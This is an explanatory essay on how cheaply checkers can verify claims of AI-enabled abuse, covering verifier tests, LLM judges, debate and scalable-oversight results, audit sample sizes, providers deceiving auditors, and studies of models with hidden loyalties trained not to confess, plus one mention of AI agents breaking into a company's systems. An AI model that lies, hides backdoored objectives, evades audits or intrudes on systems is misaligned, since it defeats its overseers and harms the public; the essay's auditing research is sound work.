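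The verifier gets this protection by asking random questions, which the prover can't prepare for. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, X and Y, gives a third table, Z. For tables with n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. In a test named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, the verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies Y by r and X by the result, and compares the outcome with Z times r. This takes about 3n² steps, and a wrong Z passes at most half the time. With n = 1,000, twenty tests take 60 million steps, compared with a billion for the full product, and a wrong Z has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. With n = 10,000, twenty tests take 0.6% as many steps as the full product, down from 6%.

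Classical theory assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues instead model a tired human verifier. In their example, someone who multiplies the tables directly may accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time through slips alone. Five Freivalds tests with the same total effort reduce that to 3.3%, but they make the reviewer slightly more likely to reject a correct product. Zhang and colleagues assumed the error rates for this example and didn't measure them in people.

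Their other example shows random checking at its weakest. A language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no clashes. The organiser draws one requirement at random from a list of J requirements and compares it with the records. If only one requirement fails, each draw has a 1/J chance of hitting it. With 1,000 requirements, the organiser needs 2,995 draws to get the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, which is three times the work of reading the whole list. (Avoiding repeats brings it down to 950, which is hardly a saving.)

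So a single wrong entry in the table makes at least half of the possible tests fail, whereas a single clash in the schedule makes only one in a thousand fail. Theorists proved around 1990 that a prover can recast a huge range of claims so that almost any spot check would expose a false one. These include the claim that *no* selection of payments adds up to the missing sum. But the prover has to do the recasting, which can take an enormous amount of computation, and an aggressor has no reason to cooperate.

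### What language models show

Most claims about misconduct are made in ordinary language, which has no equivalent of the Freivalds test. Checkers will often use language models to judge these claims, so it matters whether judging an answer takes a model less compute than producing one.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o used 483 tokens per problem when solving them itself, and got 95.2% right. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the solutions and GPT-4o only judged them, GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem, 60% fewer, and 95.4% of the solutions it accepted were right.

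The saving is tiny compared with factoring, and it is smaller than it looks. Qwen3-4B used another 551 tokens per problem to write its solutions, and it was already right 93.8% of the time on its own, so the judge had little room to improve the results. GPT-4o also had to read those solutions, and the 193 tokens can't include that reading because the solutions alone were longer. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, reading takes as much arithmetic as writing, although AI companies usually charge less for it. GPT-4o therefore probably used more operations as a judge than as a solver.

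How well a model catches mistakes depends heavily on which model made them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without really understanding the problem, whereas strong models make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

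In one of the problems, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, and answered 25/36 instead of 26/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, even though it had worked out the right one while judging a weaker model's muddled attempt at the same problem.

Judges also reject correct solutions to hard problems, because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answer may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the judge had made such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections they examined on hard problems. A judge that works this way repeats the producer's work, so it saves little. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy stopped improving with the judge's capability at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Current models are far stronger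 than the ones tested, but the study included models that reason at length before answering, and they also had more trouble with the errors of stronger solvers.

"Models verify better than they generate" can also mean several things. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026; not the Davidson at Forethought) distinguishes factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. The factual gap is between recognising a fact and recalling it. For example, a model may correctly confirm that Paris is the capital of France but fail to name the capital when asked. The computational gap is the one behind P and NP. The aesthetic gap is between recognising good work and being able to produce it.

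To see where the factual gap comes from, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to confirm it longer when training moved on to other subjects. Recent OpenAI and Google models showed a similar pattern with share prices and basketball scores. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer to an open question but often confirmed both the old and new answers.

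The computational gap is far more useful to a checker than a model's ability to recognise a statement. Anyone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the two primes, but a model that recognises a statement has probably read something like it, which doesn't make the statement correct. A reporter who asks a model whether a certain general commands the capital's garrison may get a "yes" both for the general who left last month and for the successor. The reporter can resolve this with a current staff list but not with more compute.

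### Where checking costs more than producing

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that verification isn't easier than generation in general. NP consists by definition of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so checking looks easy there. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually finishes. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell for every possible program whether it halts.

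Customers who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for a simpler one or for a proof. This works when the producer wants their approval, but it doesn't help an investigator who has obtained a ministry's software and has to work with whatever is there. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, makes a similar point about formal grammars: the producer of a text can choose how difficult it is, while the reader has to take it as it comes.

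The makers of RSA-896 picked two primes and multiplied them, which took almost no time. Recovering those primes from the product took 30 GPU-years. An aggressor with a secret is in the makers' position, and an investigator without inside help is in Weis's. If an insider hands over the primes, the investigator only has to multiply them to check.

Hidden flaws work in much the same way. A reviewer who wants to rule out flaws in a million lines of code has to check every line, even though an attacker needs only one place to plant a flaw. Once somebody has found the flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, if necessary by running the attack. Checking therefore involves both search and confirmation, and only confirmation reliably takes little compute. Search can easily become a race task, like reviewing every trade in a market.

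Optimists add that most of the tricks exposed so far are easy to follow once someone explains them. This is some evidence, but less than it seems, because a trick that nobody could follow would probably never have been exposed.

It also matters whether a claim is existential or universal. "Here is a case where the system reported a protester to the police" is existential, and one good record confirms it. "The system never does this" is universal and has to hold for every input. If a hidden instruction responds to a phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases, and trying a billion a second would take about 3,200 years. (Sampling a system's behaviour can still reveal a good deal about common faults.)

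This difference usually favours the accuser, because an aggressor who denies all abuse is making the universal claim. It works against checkers who must give the all-clear, for example before an army buys a model.

Brandolini's law, a quip by the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini, holds that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Nobody should take the figure literally, but the problem is real. The law is consistent with the verification asymmetry in NP problems, because that asymmetry compares checking an answer with producing a *correct* one, whereas a liar can produce claims without the work of making them correct. If the factor were ten, the checker would need ten times the aggressor's compute to refute everything, so matching the aggressor's compute would fall far short.

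The usual defence is to put the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim and to ignore claims made without evidence. This saves the checker work, but it also excludes people who are telling the truth and have no documents, such as a frightened clerk.

Computer scientists ran into a version of this problem in 2026. In November, the public list of submissions for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 papers, against about 800 for the two previous editions. The STOC 2027 program committee (2026) writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers. The conference makes submissions public under their authors' names, requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work, and allows reviewers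 to use AI too.

The cap and the video make submitting harder, so the reviewers don't have to handle every paper that people might otherwise send. A conference can impose such rules because authors want their papers accepted, but a newsroom can't make people who send it fabricated documents record a video first. It can still choose what to read first, and it needs to publish only what it has confirmed, so a flood of fabricated documents slows it down without forcing it to refute each one.

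### Whether a weaker checker can judge a stronger system

Open models trail the best closed models by some months, so a checker using one may have to judge the work of a more capable system. Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate fell from 68% to 17%, which suggests that this will be difficult if the checker's model only reads the stronger system's answer.

One proposal is debate, where two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them, ideally without needing to understand the whole argument. Suppose one model presents an argument of 1,024 steps and the other disputes it. Repeated halving, the method that finds an altered entry in a log, narrows the dispute to one step in ten rounds, and the judge has to assess only that step.

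Real debates are messier, but there is some evidence for the idea. Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which people and models judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In other experiments they cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Those judges caught some bad arguments, but they varied widely on individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

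In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap in capability. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9%. They had models of different strengths play four oversight games against each other and fitted curves relating a model's skill at each game to its general rating.

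From these curves they calculated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points, allowing for intermediate steps in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The calculated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about computer code and 9.4% for a wargame. All four rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

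These estimates come from simple games and are not forecasts for real audits, but they are still evidence against the premise that judging is generally much easier than producing. If it were, an overseer should do far better than a chess player rated 400 points below their opponent, and in three of the four games it does barely better. Debate looks better, although a judge who tossed a coin would also pick the right side of a two-sided question about half the time.

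More encouragingly, on one set of questions, the judges' ratings rose with general capability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. If that held widely, judging a debate would be close to a threshold task, because a good enough judge would remain good enough as the debaters improved. On another set, neither side's ratings changed much.

In a debate, the judge can be weaker than the system it is judging, but the opposing debater can't be much weaker, or it will miss the flaw and the flaw will never reach the judge. Checkers would therefore need brief access to a model close to the aggressor's in quality. They would need far less compute than the aggressor has, since a debate over one claim uses very little.

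### Which claims about abuse are cheap to confirm

Applied to a power grab, all this gives quite different answers for claims that may appear in the same news story.

| Claim | What would confirm it | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| These eleven payments add up to the missing sum | The payment records | Hardly at all |
| On this date the system reported a protester | An authentic record of the event | Hardly at all |
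| The minister's two statements contradict each other | Both statements in full | With their length |
| None of these million automated orders broke the law | A review of every order | In proportion to the number of orders |
| The software has no hidden instruction | A formal proof, if the developer can supply one | Beyond any budget if the checker has to try every input |
| The stronger system's plan is safe | A critic of similar ability | With the capability of the system |
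| The director meant to stay in office illegally | Testimony, messages and context | Compute matters little |

The claims about the payments and the protester are easy to check because somebody has already found the evidence. Confirming it takes the same effort whether finding it took a lot of work or a clerk came across it by accident. The checker still has to know that the record is genuine, which a multiplication can't establish.

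Record-keeping rules can make some hard-to-check claims easier to check. If the law requires a ministry to log every instruction that anyone gives its AI systems, an investigator can check the claim "nobody ordered this" by searching one file. The search is reliable only if the log is complete, which is itself a universal claim. An official who kept a copy of one missing order can disprove that claim.

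## How much an outside auditor must ask, see and compute

If no insider has handed over a record, an auditor may have only black-box access to the system. The number of questions the auditor must ask depends on what they want to know, and hardly at all on the model's size.

### Estimating an average

Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to rule on permits for demonstrations, and an auditor wants to know what share of applications it refuses. The auditor picks n applications at random from the kind that people really send, submits them and counts the refusals. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far the sample is likely to stray from the truth. The chance that the share in the sample is off by ε or more is at most

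2e^(−2nε²)

The auditor chooses an acceptable error ε and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it, sets the expression equal to δ and solves for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. Then ln 40 is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 738 queries. An error of one point takes 25 times as many, about 18,400. (The market regulator's sample of 1,070 trades, for three points, relied on the bell curve, which is an approximation. Hoeffding's guarantee holds for any sample size and asks for about 2,050.)

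The formula doesn't include any property of the model, so the auditor would still need 738 queries if the ministry switched to a system that took a hundred times as much compute to train. A larger model needs more computation for each answer, but the total stays small. At 1,000 tokens per query, 738 queries to Kimi K3 would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one part in 38 million of the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Estimating an average is therefore one of the clearest threshold tasks an auditor will meet.

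### Finding something rare

The same 738 queries reveal little about rare behaviour. If a system misbehaves in a share p of its answers, the chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get that chance to 5% or less, n has to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. An auditor therefore needs about 300 queries for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in a hundred answers, and about three million for behaviour that occurs once in a million.

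By the same rule, an auditor who finds nothing wrong in 738 answers can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of bad answers is below about 0.4%. A system that answers a billion questions a day could still give up to about four million bad answers in that time.

The aggressor chooses p and can make it smaller with almost no extra compute. Random queries have no practical chance of finding a hidden instruction that waits for one particular five-word phrase. As p shrinks, the checker's work grows enormously while the aggressor's barely changes, which fits neither of the usual patterns.

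An auditor with a good guess about when the system would misbehave needs fewer queries. A loyalty meant for use in a coup presumably has to affect orders about troops. If it acts in one of every million queries overall but in one of every thousand about troop movements, an auditor who asks only about troop movements needs about 3,000 queries. This reduction comes from knowing how coups work, and it disappears if the aggressor has set a password that triggers the loyalty.

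### Comparing two groups

Auditors often want to know whether a system treats some people worse than others. Demographic parity is the usual measure, and Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, call it a standard choice. It compares the shares of two groups that get a favourable decision:

gap = P(favourable | group 1) − P(favourable | group 0)

If the ministry grants permits to 80% of applicants from government strongholds and 60% of those from opposition districts, the gap is 20 percentage points. Yan and Zhang began the study of how to estimate this gap with few queries in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022). They describe a small gap as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The ministry would also fail the four-fifths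 rule, since 60 is 75% of 80.

By the same inequality, measuring the gap to within five points takes 1,476 queries for each group, or 2,952 in all. Again, this number doesn't depend on the model's size. But a gap doesn't establish a motive, because applicants from opposition districts might simply miss more deadlines. The auditor would need to check the applications to find out.

The queries also have to resemble the cases the system handles. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, trained a model on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000, and audited it with people from other states. The true gap between men and women was 0.01, but the audits were wrong by about 0.13 on average. Profiles from six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have led an auditor to the wrong verdict, and more queries from Utah would only have made the auditor more confident in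 it.

### Why cleverer questions may not help

An auditor cannot always use spare compute to choose better questions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for one important case, in which a company answers the auditor's questions and then swaps in a different model. The new model must repeat every answer already given, in case the auditor asks again, but it may answer any other question differently.

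If the company's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, then an answer about one person gives the auditor no information about anybody else. Only the number of people checked in each group matters. The parity gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2, and after the audit the range still open to the company is

2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor checked. Checking 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8. No way of choosing the people improves on picking them at random in the same proportions, however much compute goes into the choice.

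The researchers also tested four kinds of model on three datasets. Simple linear models left the company little room on the larger datasets, while flexible tree-based models left it close to the maximum on two of the three. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) shows that well-chosen queries can save work when the model comes from a more limited class, but large neural networks generally don't come from such a class.

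*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much damage the swap can do. If 500 of 1,000 people are approved in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another, the gap in approval rates is 10 points. To widen it as far as possible, the company would reverse the 500 refusals in the favoured group and the 400 approvals in the other. An auditor who checks the best possible 400 cases blocks 400 of those 900 reversals, but the other 500 still raise the gap to 60 points.

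These results concern a single audit whose verdict is supposed to hold afterwards. An auditor who returns a month later with 2,952 fresh random queries can measure the new model as accurately as the first audit measured the old one, so the total work grows with the number of audits. Repeated audits help only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else.

### Access, data and compute varied together

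An auditor with deeper access might see, besides the model's answer, the score that indicates how close the decision was, or the numbers the model calculates in its hidden layers before it answers. Companies resist giving this access because it could expose trade secrets.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked how far data and compute can replace access. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to read information from the audited model and output a verdict. They varied how deep into the model the probe could read, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had, and ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

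In the fairness task, the probe estimated the parity gap of small classifiers (models that make yes-or-no decisions) using between 4 and 100 queries. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 such classifiers on artificial data in order to know the right answers.

In the manipulation task, a hypothetical developer who was asked about one case sometimes reported the model's decision on a different one. The probe had to identify the false answers. The audited models were again small classifiers, about 1,500 of them.

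For lie detection, the researchers used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The researchers instructed each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asked whether a statement was true. When instructed to deceive, Meta's Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The probe had between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters for each level of access, so even the smallest language model had 800,000 times as many parameters as the probe's largest setting.

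The results for manipulation and lies are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap (fall in average error) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10, with all but small probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
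| Manipulated answers (rise in AUROC) | 0.08 from the score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, 0.05 from the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies (rise in AUROC) | 0.13 from the layer nearest the output, at most 0.01 from each further layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

Access added little to the fairness audits because a parity gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and the auditor already has those answers. Access was decisive for detecting manipulation. When the probe saw only the yes-or-no decision, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or number of queries, because a plausible false answer looks the same as a true one and more compute can't supply the missing information.

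In lie detection, data and access to the model could partly substitute for each other. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. On Mistral's model, extra data made up for the missing layer. Extra compute never came close to doing so, since a probe 25 times as large added so little. Goyal and colleagues think this leaves room for bargaining, because a company that refuses to open its model further might offer more queries instead.

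### What the small probes leave out

A probe with 30,000 parameters takes very little compute, but someone also has to run the audited model. In the lie study, this took 2.4 GPU-hours for about 20,800 transcripts across the four language models. Training probes for every combination of settings took another 458 GPU-hours, but a real auditor could skip nearly all of that, leaving a total that a newspaper could afford.

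The labelled examples are much harder to come by. The lie probes learned from a public dataset called Liars' Bench. Its makers kept a statement only if the model had judged it correctly under at least four neutral prompts, so that a wrong answer under orders to deceive really was a lie. In the fairness task, the probes learned from 1,155 classifiers whose gaps the researchers already knew. Nobody has a thousand near-copies of a ministry's system with known faults. (For parity the auditor can do without a probe and just count, as Hoeffding's inequality allows.)

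The probes also did badly on unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew an answer. On one kind it fell to about 0.5 for two of the three models tested. More training transcripts usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and deeper access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned the details of one kind of deception. An aggressor's system would presumably lie in ways that no public dataset contains, so 0.67 seems a better guide to a real investigation than 0.99, though even 0.67 may be too high.

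Outside investigators rarely get as much access as these experiments allowed. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. These researchers could not query the main model involved.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

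The query counts above hold only if auditors and the public get the same answers. A provider that knows which questions come from an auditor can answer those differently and leave its service unchanged. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that hiding a disparity this way may take only a few false answers. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers hide one percentage point of disparity.

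One defence, described in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), is for the auditor to collect cases with known correct answers, such as posts that a moderation filter should clearly let through. If the provider's answers differ from the correct ones too often, the provider is probably altering them. The auditor has to allow for honest mistakes, so small manipulations can still go undetected. The auditor must also keep the cases secret and can't use a public benchmark, because a provider that knows the cases can always construct answers that look both fair and honest.

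Another defence keeps the provider from learning which questions count. In the protocol that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose, the two sides agree on a long list of cases and the provider commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves a random selection through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which entries somebody has looked up. The auditor also includes a few test cases whose true answers it already has, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer. With k test cases, the chance of catching the provider is

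1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where m is the number of altered answers among n, and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a test case.

In the earlier audit of 400 cases, with five test cases and q = 0.8, a provider that alters two answers has a 2% chance of getting caught. If the provider instead has to answer 2,000 cases without knowing which 400 the auditor will read, altering 220 answers would make it 95% sure of passing, by the paper's formula, but would raise the chance of detection to 37%. The formula gives a sufficient number, so a provider willing to take more risk might alter fewer. In the paper's experiments on real datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it did poorly when one group was very small.

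The auditor does very little of the computation. Looking up one entry in a 128-kibibyte database, which has room for a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond. The provider has to produce all those answers, so the protocol puts most of the computing on the party under suspicion. But only a regulator with legal powers can impose such a protocol, not a reporter.

A third approach spreads the audit over several organisations, such as hospitals, employers and charities, each with its own realistic cases. They don't have to share private files, because measuring the parity gap only requires each organisation to report how many people it asked about in each of the two groups and how many in each group got a positive decision. But a participant working for the provider can invent its numbers. In an example with 20 honest auditors and a language model that flagged toxic comments, two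 dishonest auditors could shrink a gap of 23 points until the model passed as fair.

Biswas and colleagues therefore run the audit in rounds, giving each auditor a fixed number of queries per round. Every auditor compares the others' new counts with their earlier ones and gives less weight to any that don't fit. Auditors who draw honestly from the same files stay consistent, unlike those who keep adjusting their numbers to cancel out everyone else's. In their experiments, no moderately or very unfair model passed even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, though the verdict on nearly fair models was less reliable. They assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, which is optimistic if an aggressor has planted several of them.

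None of these defences needs compute anywhere near the provider's. They need secrets, legal powers or honest partners.

### The search for a hidden objective

A secret loyalty is harder to audit than a parity gap because the auditor doesn't know what to measure. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave teams of auditors a language model with a hidden objective to find. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

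This is good evidence that deeper access matters, but it comes from one model and very few teams. The successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show which made the difference.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained each version not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens (about 19,000 words) per investigation and then made ten guesses. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

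With an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings of text, which the audited model continued, and the agent read the results. Tools based on the model's internal state did worse overall than the best black-box tools, and one that was meant to steer that state towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. So an auditor can uncover a good deal with black-box access, provided they can feed the model raw text, which a public chat service may not allow.

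The two studies are less at odds than they seem. Access to the training data may have helped the successful teams most, and the agent in AuditBench had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes overlooked relevant evidence its tools had turned up, or drew the wrong conclusion from it. A more capable investigator might therefore gain more from looking inside the model being audited. If so, the agent was limited by the quality of the auditor's model, not by the number of tokens.

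The audit's success depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. If the audited model had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. If the model had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself, and the researchers had then used the stronger of two methods to train it against confessing, the tool's advantage largely disappeared. An aggressor who works harder at concealment can therefore make the audit harder, as in a race task. Every investigation had the same budget of 25,000 tokens, so the study did not test whether a hundred times as many would have closed the gap.

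All 56 models had a hidden behaviour planted in them, and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

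## Outside audits of algorithms in use

Real audits differ from experiments in that the party being audited, not the researchers, usually decides what the auditor gets to see, unless a law overrides that decision.

### A welfare model that fits on a laptop

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the original version. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, examined how the model worked with WIRED and several Dutch partners, and they published the results in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

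Lighthouse filed freedom-of-information requests, and the city released the model, which public agencies rarely do. The city also released the training data by accident, because the files behind some charts it sent the reporters contained records, without names, of 12,707 people it had investigated. The reporters could therefore change one detail about a person, such as sex or command of Dutch, and see how the score changed. Being a woman, a parent, young or weak in Dutch tended to raise it. Some inputs were caseworkers' impressions, including of a person's appearance.

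The model consists of 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. If each series has ten questions, scoring all 12,707 people takes about 64 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in roughly a second. Changing each of the model's 315 inputs in turn for every person would take 20 billion comparisons, or a few minutes, which is still far less time than it took to get the files.

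Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's Court of Audit, which had a right to the records, warned that the model could produce biased results. The journalists later showed in detail what it had done to people.

### Watching a platform through its users

Platforms show every user something different, so an outsider can't see what the public sees by opening the site. The NYU Ad Observatory, run by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy at New York University, got around this in 2020 by having several thousand volunteers install a browser extension. The extension copied the political ads that Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's public library of political ads left out most of that targeting information.

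Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop. In August 2021 it closed the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the ad library and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking popular posts. Facebook said it was protecting privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator. Two days later, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research, but the accounts stayed closed.

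Some of the team's work survived because they had collected the data earlier. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), by Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, examined 33.8 million ads from about 215,000 advertisers. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more political ads than it correctly detected. In the United States, 55% of the ads it labelled political were not political.

A more recent audit did not need the platform's permission. X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks and surveyed their opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions, including the war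 in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Moving the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news outlets, and users who had started following conservative activists kept following them after the algorithm was turned off.

This is strong evidence of what the algorithm did, but it can't establish whether anyone at X wanted that result. The results appeared in *Nature* about three years after the experiment, when the 2024 election was already over. More chips would have saved very little of that time, because the experiment took seven weeks and the researchers had to recruit participants, survey them and publish the results.

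Contracts are a more serious obstacle to outside audits than chips are. Under terms that X introduced in November 2024, anyone who views more than a million posts in a day owes the company $15,000 per million. Reading a million posts of 50 tokens each with the language model Kimi K3 takes about 10¹⁹ operations, or around three hours on a chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second. The penalty is presumably hundreds of times the price of those three hours.

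American criminal law is less of a threat to outside auditors than it once seemed. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers don't violate the main anti-hacking statute by opening fake accounts against a website's terms. The company can still sue them or close the accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, describes the same problem at AI companies, where a researcher who tests a model for misuse may break the terms of service and lose access. The paper calls on companies to promise not to sue or ban people who do such research in good faith.

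### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The simpler route covers public data, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits, can ask the platform for it directly. The other route covers internal data. A national regulator first vets the researchers and their security arrangements, then sends the platform a formal request. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, which include effects on elections and civic debate. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules for this second route took effect only in October 2025.

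In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms forbade eligible researchers to scrape this data (copy pages automatically), and the Commission found that X's application process put needless barriers in their way. The decision also covered X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive. The fine followed a two-year investigation and was the first under these rules, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

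The Commission didn't have to prove what the data would have revealed, because withholding it was itself the breach, and that spares the checker a great deal of work. On 15 July 2026 the EU announced that it had accepted measures X proposed to remedy infringements behind the fine (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). But X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the case, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the company. A Commission spokesperson quoted by Cook and Chan called making such laws the EU's "sovereign right".

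The law worked against a company with business to lose in Europe, but it took two years, which is a long time in a power grab. Article 40 also applies only to large platforms and search engines, so it gives nobody a right to examine a ministry's internal system or an AI company's unreleased model.

### Guests at Anthropic

No law gave outsiders a general right to inspect AI companies, so the most thorough audits of 2026 happened by invitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra's worst case depends on this kind of feedback, in which AI accelerates AI research.

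Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, from August to October, or a little over half a working year for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

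*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but, by this account, didn't ask to try the models or get the chance to. It also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, which an outsider can't learn from product launches alone.

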